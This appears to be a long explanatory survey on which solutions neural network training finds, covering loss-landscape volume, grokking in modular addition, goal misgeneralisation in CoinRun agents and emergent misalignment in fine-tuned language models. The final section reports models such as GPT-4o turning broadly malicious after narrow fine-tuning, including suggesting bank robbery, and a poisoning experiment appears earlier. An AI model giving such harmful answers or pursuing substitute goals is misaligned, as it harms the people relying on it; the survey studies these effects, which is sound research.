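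Momentum carries part of each step into the next. Any one of the three additions recovered most of the lost accuracy, and any two brought accuracy to within 0.7 points of that reached from an ordinary start. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with three other architectures and on three other datasets, although DenseNet lost less accuracy than the other architectures.

The bad solution was no farther from the original random weights than the good one. As a fraction of the length of the final weights, the distance was 0.95 when plain SGD trained on true labels from the beginning and 0.88 when it trained on random labels first. In the second case, switching to the true labels moved the weights by only 0.21. SGD changed the memorising network just enough to correct its answers on the training images and left most of what it had memorised in place. Similarly, in linear regression, gradient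 descent keeps whatever part of the starting weights the data do not determine.

With all three additions, the relative distance from the memorising start was 12.4. This is the distance divided by the length of the final weights, so the starting weights must have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones. Most of the distance therefore comes from the weights shrinking.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit restraints, such as the weight penalty, matter more than researchers had assumed, because they also steer the search when it is far from a solution. Plain SGD reaches 84.8% from an ordinary start, so the narrower conclusion is that its implicit bias depends on where it starts. Peleg and Hein's guessed networks also fitted the training data before SGD began, yet SGD improved them. The weights of those networks came from a narrow random distribution, whereas long training on random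 labels leads to weights that a random draw would practically never produce. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with explanations based on volume, which assume an ordinary random start. They used standard step sizes throughout and note that unusually large steps might also let plain SGD escape the bad solutions.

### Measuring the volume around a network

Huang and colleagues proposed that ordinary training misses the bad solutions because they occupy so little volume. To measure it, start at the trained weights and walk in a straight line in a random direction u until the loss exceeds a cutoff. Call the distance r(u). The points that one can reach in this way form a star-shaped neighbourhood, with volume

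V = ω_N × average of r(u)^N

where N is the number of weights, ω_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions, and the average runs over all directions. The power N turns small differences in width into huge differences in volume. In a network with 270,000 weights, a radius that is 9% longer in every direction gives about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. With a loss cutoff of 0.1 and 3,000 random directions, Huang and colleagues found a gap of at least that size between good and bad solutions on the house numbers.

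Sampling random directions, however, gives a volume that is far too small. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and it leaves the ellipsoid once its components along the short axes become too large. Almost every direction therefore gives a radius of about 1.4. Because volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, the estimate is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. The formula is exact, but nearly all of the average comes from directions so rare that no sample will contain them. Even the best of several thousand random directions would reduce the error by only a few dozen orders of magnitude.

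Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduce the error by choosing long directions more often and correcting for the choice. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P to get v = Pu, measure the radius r along v, and average

r^N / |v|^N

in place of r^N. The matrix has determinant 1, so it preserves volumes. In the ellipsoid above, the ideal P shrinks the short axes by a factor of 10 and stretches the long ones by the same factor. Every direction then gives exactly 10^1000, the correct value.

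For a real network, nobody knows the ideal matrix. Scherlis and Belrose instead build one from estimates of how steeply the loss curves along each weight, using, for example, the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. They can compare two matrices by the size of the volume estimates they give. By a standard inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so if one estimate is much larger than the other, it is almost certainly more accurate. The corrected estimates were larger than the uncorrected ones, but it is unclear how close they are to the true volume.

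They also measure the neighbourhood by its probability under the distribution of the initial weights. This probability is always finite, whereas the neighbourhood can extend infinitely far because some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, have no effect. They replace the loss with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and require the changed network's outputs to stay close to those of the original.

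They used this method to compare an ordinary and a poisoned version of ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction. Its volume had been larger for much of the run but fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on fresh images and the loss on the poison set also diverged strongly from each other. The difference also appeared when they measured the volumes on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Measuring local volume can thus show that a network will generalise badly without testing it on the inputs where it fails.

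### One chance in 10^360,000,000

Scherlis and Belrose also applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that a random draw from its initial distribution would give a network within 0.01 nats of KL divergence from the trained model about once in

10^(3.6 × 10^8)

draws. That is a factor of nearly 10^12 for each weight. The true probability may be much higher, since the method tends to underestimate.

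This number is the prior probability of one neighbourhood. To tell whether the trained model is an atypical solution, we would have to compare that probability with the prior probability of all the other weights that fit the data equally well, because each of them may lie in a neighbourhood just as improbable.

In the linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, comparing local volumes can even mislead, because the solution with the larger local volume is the atypical one. Under the bell-curve prior, a small ball around the smallest-norm solution has about e^450, or 10^195, times the probability of an equal ball around a random solution, yet random draws almost never land near the smallest-norm solution.

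Nor does volume alone settle what training finds. For two regions A and B of weights that fit the data, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two terms:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and volume is the region's prior probability. Density is how much more often training ends there, averaged over the region, than its volume would suggest. In one form of their volume hypothesis, the first term outweighs the second. The ConvNeXt result supports this only indirectly, because it compares the surroundings of two individual networks, whereas A and B would have to include every network of each kind.

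### The local learning coefficient

One can also describe a neighbourhood by how fast it shrinks as the cutoff tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ as the exponent in

V(c) ~ c^λ

for c close to zero, where the full formula has a constant factor and sometimes a power of log c as well. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to c, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes and λ = 1/4. If c falls by a factor of 10,000, the disc shrinks by the same factor, but the second region shrinks only by a factor of 10.

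When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is N/2. In neural networks it is usually lower, because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. Halving an already small tolerance takes about λ extra bits to specify the weights, so a solution with a low λ needs little precision.

The coefficient λ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain that the theory predicts that, for solutions with about the same training loss on m examples, the posterior share of a neighbourhood falls roughly as m^(−λ). With 10,000 examples, if one solution's λ is 2 lower than another's, its neighbourhood has roughly 10^8 times the posterior share, ignoring constant factors.

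λ and volume differ mainly because of those constants. Suppose one solution has V(c) = 10^−10 × c and another has V(c) = c³. The first has the lower λ, but at a cutoff of 0.01 its volume is 10^−12 and the second's is 10^−6. The first has the larger volume only when c is below 10^−5. λ and a measured volume can therefore rank solutions differently, because λ is the rate at which volume shrinks as c approaches zero, while a measured volume is the size at one chosen cutoff.

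Lau and colleagues estimate λ by taking noisy gradient steps around the solution and multiplying the average rise in loss by m / ln m. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum gave a lower λ and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero. This supports a link between λ and generalisation among solutions to the same training set, but it doesn't show that a low λ causes better generalisation.

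### Flatness and rescaling

Both measures refine the older idea that flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, generalise better than sharp ones. One argument for this is that small weight changes shift the decision boundary, so a solution can be flat only if it has a wide margin between the boundary and the training examples. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' poisoned network on the spiral had many training points on small islands of their own class, right beside the boundary. Another argument is that a flat solution needs fewer digits per weight, which makes its description shorter.

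Flatness does not always lead to the right answer. Huang and colleagues built a problem in which a circle separates two classes of points arranged in rings. Training found the circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide. When they narrowed the gap, so that the circle would pass very close to many points, SGD found irregular boundaries that wrapped around individual points and stayed farther from most of the other points.

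Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017, that one can change the flatness of a network without changing what it computes. For example, the model w₂w₁x with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² computes the same function and has zero loss at the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The steepest curvature of the loss at these points is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it also changes the curvature but not the function, so any function the network can compute can be represented by weights where the loss is sharp.

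Rescaling does not always change volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko calculate in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) that the star-shaped area in this two-weight model is the same at every such point, because rescaling stretches one axis as much as it squeezes the other. Volume does change when the two layers have different numbers of weights. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by 2^1000, or about 10^301. Huang et al. and Fan et al. therefore measure each step relative to the size of the weights it changes. The coefficient λ needs no such correction, because a smooth, reversible change of variables alters small volumes only by bounded factors and leaves the exponent unchanged.

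### Sharp solutions from larger datasets

Fan and colleagues then produced solutions that generalise well and are sharp by nearly every measure they tried. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images and measured all the solutions using only the loss on the 60 images. Every solution fit those images. The network trained on 60 images had by far the largest volume and a test accuracy of about 67.5%, while the one trained on 60,000 had a much smaller volume and reached 97.7%. The ordering was the same on CIFAR-10.

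So with 60 images the better solution exists, but its volume is small, and training finds a larger, worse one. Adding data changes which solution is largest. Each added image raises the loss for some of the weights that used to fit, so almost all volumes shrink. Solutions that get the new images wrong lose all their volume, and one that was comparatively small before becomes the largest left.

For MNIST, the longest measured radius fell roughly as the number of images to the power −0.18, so ten times as many images shorten it by about a third. In the network used, which has about 235,000 weights, that reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

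In the poisoning experiments, a poisoned network has to fit more examples than an ordinary one, which would reduce its volume even if the extra labels were correct. Fan and colleagues report that a small amount of poisoned data shrinks the volume significantly more than the same amount of correct data does. So the extra examples explain part of the difference in volume between poisoned and ordinary networks, and the wrong labels seem to explain the rest.

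They sampled 500 random directions without Scherlis and Belrose's correction, so their absolute volumes are certainly too small. The ordering is probably reliable on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the average, shortest and longest radii mostly gave the same ordering and it held at different cutoffs. On the spiral, the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

The older evidence for flatness still holds when the training set is fixed. Under that condition, Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches led to larger volumes and better test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that lowers the highest loss in a small region around the weights. Flatness is thus some guide to which of two solutions from the same data is better, but the gains were modest compared with those from more data.

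For the spiral and for modular arithmetic, training on larger datasets sometimes found a solution with less volume than one found with even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many small solutions of the same kind that together they take up more volume. This is still a guess because nobody has counted them, but it is another reason we can't tell which solutions are typical from the volume around one network.

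Two results on local volume in modular arithmetic appear to conflict, but they are compatible because one uses a fixed cutoff and the other uses λ, which describes the limit where the cutoff goes to zero. Fan and colleagues found that the volume at a cutoff of 0.01 shrank steadily during long training while test accuracy rose. Cullen and colleagues calculate, for a different kind of small network, that the solution that generalises has a lower λ than the one that memorises, which would give it more volume at a tight enough cutoff.

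## Modular addition: training that moves from a memorised solution to a general one

During a single training run on modular arithmetic, a network can move from a solution that generalises badly to one that generalises perfectly, even though it already fits the training data and the data never change. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17.

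Addition modulo 113 has 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs. A common set-up trains on 3,830 of them, about 30%, and leaves 8,939 unseen, so 113^8,939 (about 10^18,352) tables of answers fit the training pairs. A table picked at random from these has the right answer for about 79 of the unseen pairs.

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on several tasks of this kind. Test accuracy often rose sharply long after training accuracy had reached 100%. This delayed generalisation became known as grokking.

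Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained on 30% of the pairs with AdamW, using the whole training set for every step, so each step was one epoch (one pass through the data). AdamW's weight decay shrank all the weights by 0.1% at each step. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published run with the same modulus and split, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136. Nanda and colleagues' networks also fitted the training pairs quickly, but their test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

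### One sum through the trigonometric algorithm

Early in training, the network acts like a stored table of the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that late in training it instead turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. This works because going round a circle returns to the start, just as counting modulo 113 does.

For a frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of ka/113 of a full turn. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines those of the two inputs using the identity

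cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. It then compares the resulting angle with the angle for each possible answer c. Each frequency adds cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) to the score of c, which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

With k = 14, the number 50 becomes 700/113 of a turn, the same angle as 22/113, and 80 becomes 103/113. These add up to 125/113, the same angle as 12/113, which is also the angle for the correct answer, 17. But the angle for 25 is 11/113, so with this frequency alone 25 would score 0.998, only slightly below the score for 17.

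The network therefore uses several frequencies. In Nanda and colleagues' main model they were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how much each frequency adds to the score of three possible answers to 50 + 80, if all five have equal weight.

| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
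| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the correct answer has the highest score by a clear margin. The same calculation works for every pair, including those that were not in the training data.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful.

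### The general solution forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they looked for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss with only these frequencies kept, and the training loss with only these frequencies removed. The second loss measures how well the network fits the training pairs without the trigonometric algorithm.

Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the trigonometric algorithm for those pairs, although training and test loss barely changed. Test loss fell suddenly only after this gradual change, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, which had still been adding wrong answers on unseen pairs.

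These measures use the frequencies of the finished network, so they can't predict when a new run will generalise. The memorised solution is also much less well understood than the general one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, say that nobody knows how it works, and they measure it as what remains after removing the trigonometric part.

### Why training continues after the data are fitted

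Once a network gets every training pair right, training can still lower the loss by raising the scores of the correct answers, which makes them more probable, or by shrinking the weights, because weight decay acts roughly like a penalty on their squared length. Higher scores normally need larger weights, so there is a trade-off between the two.

Varma and colleagues argue that training moves to the general solution because that solution is more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same scores with a smaller weight norm. As a simplified example, suppose that the stored table needs 4 units of squared norm for each point of score, and the trigonometric circuit needs 1. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation.) A network that gets 10 points from the table alone has a squared norm of 40. If it gets 9 points from the table and 1 from the circuit, its scores on the training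 pairs stay the same but its squared norm falls to 37. Shifting towards the general solution therefore lowers the total loss.

For test loss to fall late, the general circuit must be more efficient than the memorising one and also grow more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this in a small simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed tables of answers, one right everywhere and one right only on the training data. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late. When both were equally fast, test loss fell at once, and when the general table was less efficient, it never fell. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient, but Varma and colleagues set the speeds by hand. Why real networks learn the general circuit more slowly is still an open question.

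### A critical amount of data

A stored table needs more weight for each pair it stores, while the trigonometric algorithm needs the same amount for any number of pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising is more efficient below a critical training set size.

To test the premise, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that the trigonometric part produced nearly all of the output. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, but the general ones did not.

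The theory also predicts that generalisation can be undone. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they were fully accurate, then continued training them on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to near zero, even though the networks had already got every pair in the subset right. They called this ungrokking. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly changed the subset size at which it happened. They had predicted this because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which solution is more efficient.

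Near the critical size, the two solutions can coexist. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with only partial test accuracy after a late rise, and many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising fully.

However, there is no single critical size. One run from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalised still got about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. At small sizes, runs from random weights also ended with a higher training loss than runs that started from a general network, so they had not found the lowest loss available. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplification.

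Their theory relies on weight decay, but other researchers have seen grokking without it, although grokking is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that an implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, an explicit restraint such as weight decay.

### Proofs that the implicit bias changes during training

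Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) that such a switch happens in a broad class of networks. They assumed that the network is smooth and homogeneous, its starting weights are multiplied by a large number α, its outputs start at zero, and training uses a small weight decay λ.

While the weights are large, a tiny relative change in them is enough to fit the data. The network then behaves like a linear model that takes as its inputs the slopes of the output with respect to each starting weight. Such a model is called a kernel predictor. In classification, it ends up with the widest margin available to that linear model. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the weights:

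|w| ≈ α e^(−λt) × a constant

At about t = (ln α)/λ, the weights are no longer large, and fitting the data requires a substantial change in their direction. Shortly afterwards, training reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for maximising the network's own margin in classification, or for minimising the norm in regression. The switch is sharp because the time between the end of the first phase and the arrival at this point is short compared with the whole delay.

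In the diagonal networks described earlier, this means that training moves from the maximum ℓ2 margin to the maximum ℓ1 margin, if it finds the best point that meets those conditions. Lyu and colleagues tested a problem with 100,000 inputs, only three of which mattered, and 256 training examples. The network fitted the examples quickly but generalised badly, and later jumped to 100% test accuracy.

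They then built data that suited the early bias instead. With 32 examples separated by a wide ℓ2 margin, test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50% with further training, so the late solution can generalise worse than the early one.

Matrix completion gave a similar result. On a scaled 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries known, the early solution set all the unknown entries to zero, as training the entries directly would. The training loss was small after about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The theorem does not cover the ReLU networks in the paper's modular-addition experiment, although they behaved as the theory suggests. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

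### The volume of memorised and general solutions

The efficiency account compares the norms of the two solutions, but it doesn't show which fills more of the weight space. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) used the molecular-dynamics form of the Wang–Landau method to estimate how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They did this for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67, with half of the pairs in the training set.

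At low training loss, networks that generalise filled more volume than networks that memorise. AdamW runs spent a long time in the small memorising region before moving to the larger generalising one. The general solution is therefore more typical by volume than the memorised one, even though it is a single function among an astronomical number that fit the training data. Fan and colleagues found that local volume shrinks during grokking, which is compatible with this because they measured the volume around one network, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the combined volume of all networks with a given accuracy.

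If general solutions fill more volume, something must delay training from reaching them. An earlier theory compared grokking to a phase transition such as freezing, in which a system must first pass through unlikely intermediate states. Those states would form a barrier, which would appear as a dip in volume between memorising and generalising networks. Zhang and colleagues found no barrier, and they compare the memorising network to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast to settle into its most stable arrangement and then changes very slowly.

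The volumes they measured depend on the bounds they set for the weights, which roughly match the range in ordinary training. A map with only two coordinates, loss and accuracy, can also hide obstacles between particular weight settings. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) makes a related objection, that the volumes don't describe how training moves and that the slowness is simply put down to weak gradients once the loss is small.

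Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser that moves towards regions with more volume. It reached general solutions with almost no delay and without any limit on the weights, and many of these solutions had a large norm. Generalising on this task therefore doesn't require a small norm, even if weight decay usually leads training to a general solution.

### What sets the length of the delay

Several studies from 2026 find that the delay is roughly proportional to

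1 / (step size × weight decay)

which is the number of steps that weight decay needs to shrink an otherwise unchanging weight by a factor of e. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up this is 1,000 steps, and test accuracy rose after about ten times as many. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives this rule and tests it on one-layer transformers with moduli from 53 to 113. The decay it measured under AdamW was exponential, as predicted, but about four times slower than the formula for plain SGD gives. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the memorising network's norm and the general one's, much like the ln α in Lyu and colleagues' theorem. It also reports that the inverse relation to step size breaks down when the steps are very small.

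Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the norm causes the delay. In ordinary runs with modulus 59, the norm was always between 54.8 and 56.4 when test accuracy rose, whether the training set held 30% or 65% of the pairs. Networks did not have to reach this range to generalise. When the researchers rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, the networks generalised at every value between 85% and 115% of the usual one. The delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling when the norm was held 10% higher. A high norm therefore slows the change without preventing it, which fits the high-norm solutions that Zhang and colleagues found.

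This result changes in networks with layer normalisation, where the size of the weights no longer sets the size of the outputs, and it carried over only partly to a different task. Other researchers have reported grokking while the weight norm was rising. Ootani (2026) also warns in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* that most reports rely on single training runs, and instead measures how often grokking occurs across many random starts.

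The formula for the delay doesn't identify the mechanism either. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that the same scaling appears in models that learn no new internal features, and cites a proof of grokking in ridge regression. The linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples shows why. Its random initial weights have a component of length 30 that the data do not affect. Training with slight weight decay fits the examples quickly, then shrinks this component from 30 to 0.3 over about 4.6/(step size × weight decay) steps. As it shrinks, the expected test error drops from about 1,800 to 900, while the training error barely changes. Here weight decay moves the model from a typical solution to an extremely atypical one, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for modular addition.

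In both models, more than one solution fits the training set. With Nanda and colleagues' training pairs, a run that stops at epoch 1,400 produces a memorised table, a run that stops at epoch 14,000 produces the trigonometric algorithm, and a run without regularisation never learns the algorithm. The solution therefore depends on when training stops and on explicit regularisation, as well as on the data.

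## Agents and language models whose training fits more than one behaviour

In modular addition, testing a network on unseen pairs shows whether it has memorised a table or learned the algorithm. Such a test cannot distinguish two behaviours that give the same output on every input from the source of the training data, because both score equally well on any test set from that source. They differ only on inputs of another kind, called out-of-distribution inputs, which researchers have to construct.

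### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

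Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same reward in those levels. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the trained agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill in the new levels but uses it to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

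An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it, because the coin may lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication with 100,000 training levels, reports that its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go to the end wall" would also explain the behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times that it got there, so "go right" describes its behaviour better. But the agent also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall in place of the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to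 go right.

The agents ignored the coin consistently across random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, so the result was not due to chance. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours substitutes that are easier to learn, for instance because they rely on simpler features. They did not measure how much of the weight space each behaviour fills, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preference comes from the architecture or the training procedure.

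### Moving a few coins

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent always went right and got the coin by accident in 55.5% of the changed levels, like the baseline agent above, it would miss the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels (44.5% of 2%), so a small difference in reward was enough to change which behaviour training selected.

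The agents could have fit the changed levels by learning "go right, except in these particular levels" instead of the intended rule, but that would not have helped in new levels, where they did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. In the test levels, the agent also went to coins outside that area, although it had never encountered one there during training.

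Other substitutes were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice fits the training data, because the rewarded object was both yellow and a line.

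In a third task, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### A hundred runs from one pre-trained model

Developers usually pre-train a language model on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it for a narrower task with much less data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same task. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

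The model was trained on MNLI to classify whether one sentence implies another. Two strategies can both do well on this training set. One uses the grammar of the sentences, and the other answers yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. This shortcut fails when word order matters. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A separate test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs built to expose such shortcuts.

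The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs, in percent. The HANS rows cover only pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test sentences | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS: with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| HANS: passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

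On the ordinary test, two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. A run's score on that test barely predicted how it would handle swapped subjects and objects. Training reliably found solutions that scored about 84% on the ordinary test, and small random differences determined which of them a run reached.

All 100 runs, however, failed on the passive sentences, so training favoured the shortcut there as consistently as it favoured going right in CoinRun. Even the best runs did only modestly better than guessing on the other sentences, so none had fully learned the grammatical strategy.

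McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima, low points surrounded by higher loss, that training is equally likely to reach. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports a version of this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, with a barrier of higher loss between them.

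How often training produces each behaviour also depends on the architecture. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with six types of network, each trained 100 times on data that allowed two generalisations. Some types learned the same generalisation in every run, while others learned different ones in different runs. They also cite a study in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables, and only a small number learned to combine them in new ways. Ten runs might easily have included none of these networks, so training may still be able to produce a solution that never appears in a few runs.

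### Harmful answers far from the training topic

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they named emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, quote 20% for the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards to show the effect, and 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance.

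The training data contain only code, so they don't determine how the model answers on other topics. Both "write insecure code and otherwise answer as before" and "be harmful on every topic" fit the data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested as teaching material.

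Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other topics in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers from any of the eight areas, but not on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to get money, for example, the model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

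Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on OpenAI o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The only training signal was a score that rewarded bad answers, and the model had no example answers to copy. Broad misalignment still appeared in several areas, which suggests that a very simple signal is enough to select it.

Some of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Experiments on emergent misalignment therefore need a control model trained the same way on harmless data.

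### Whether training can find the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution directly in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, they found that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. If efficiency means something similar here to what it means in modular addition, making a model harmful on every topic takes a smaller change to its weights than making it harmful on one topic alone.

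Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a less harmful solution by varying only how the step size changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using step sizes that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better answers on other topics than the other. Any advantage shrank as they scored more answers, so no schedule had clearly found a less harmful solution. The runs may have ended in the same minimum or in different minima that were equally bad. The test covered only one model and one dataset.

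Schreiber and Goldstein dispute that broad misalignment normally results from learning the narrow task. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. The largest model had 671 billion weights. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed.

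Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models every few steps during the roughly 40 steps of training. In the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last test before misalignment appeared. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had fully learned the task by step 8. They conclude that the misalignment comes from overtraining and that stopping early prevents it. They could not inspect the intermediate stages of GPT-4o's training, so they cut its step size to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

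Bad medical advice gave a different result.

| | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in broad misalignment | 28% | All 12 models |
| Average progress when misalignment appeared | 93% | 38.6% |
| Early stopping kept at least 90% of the task | 5 of 7 runs | Never |

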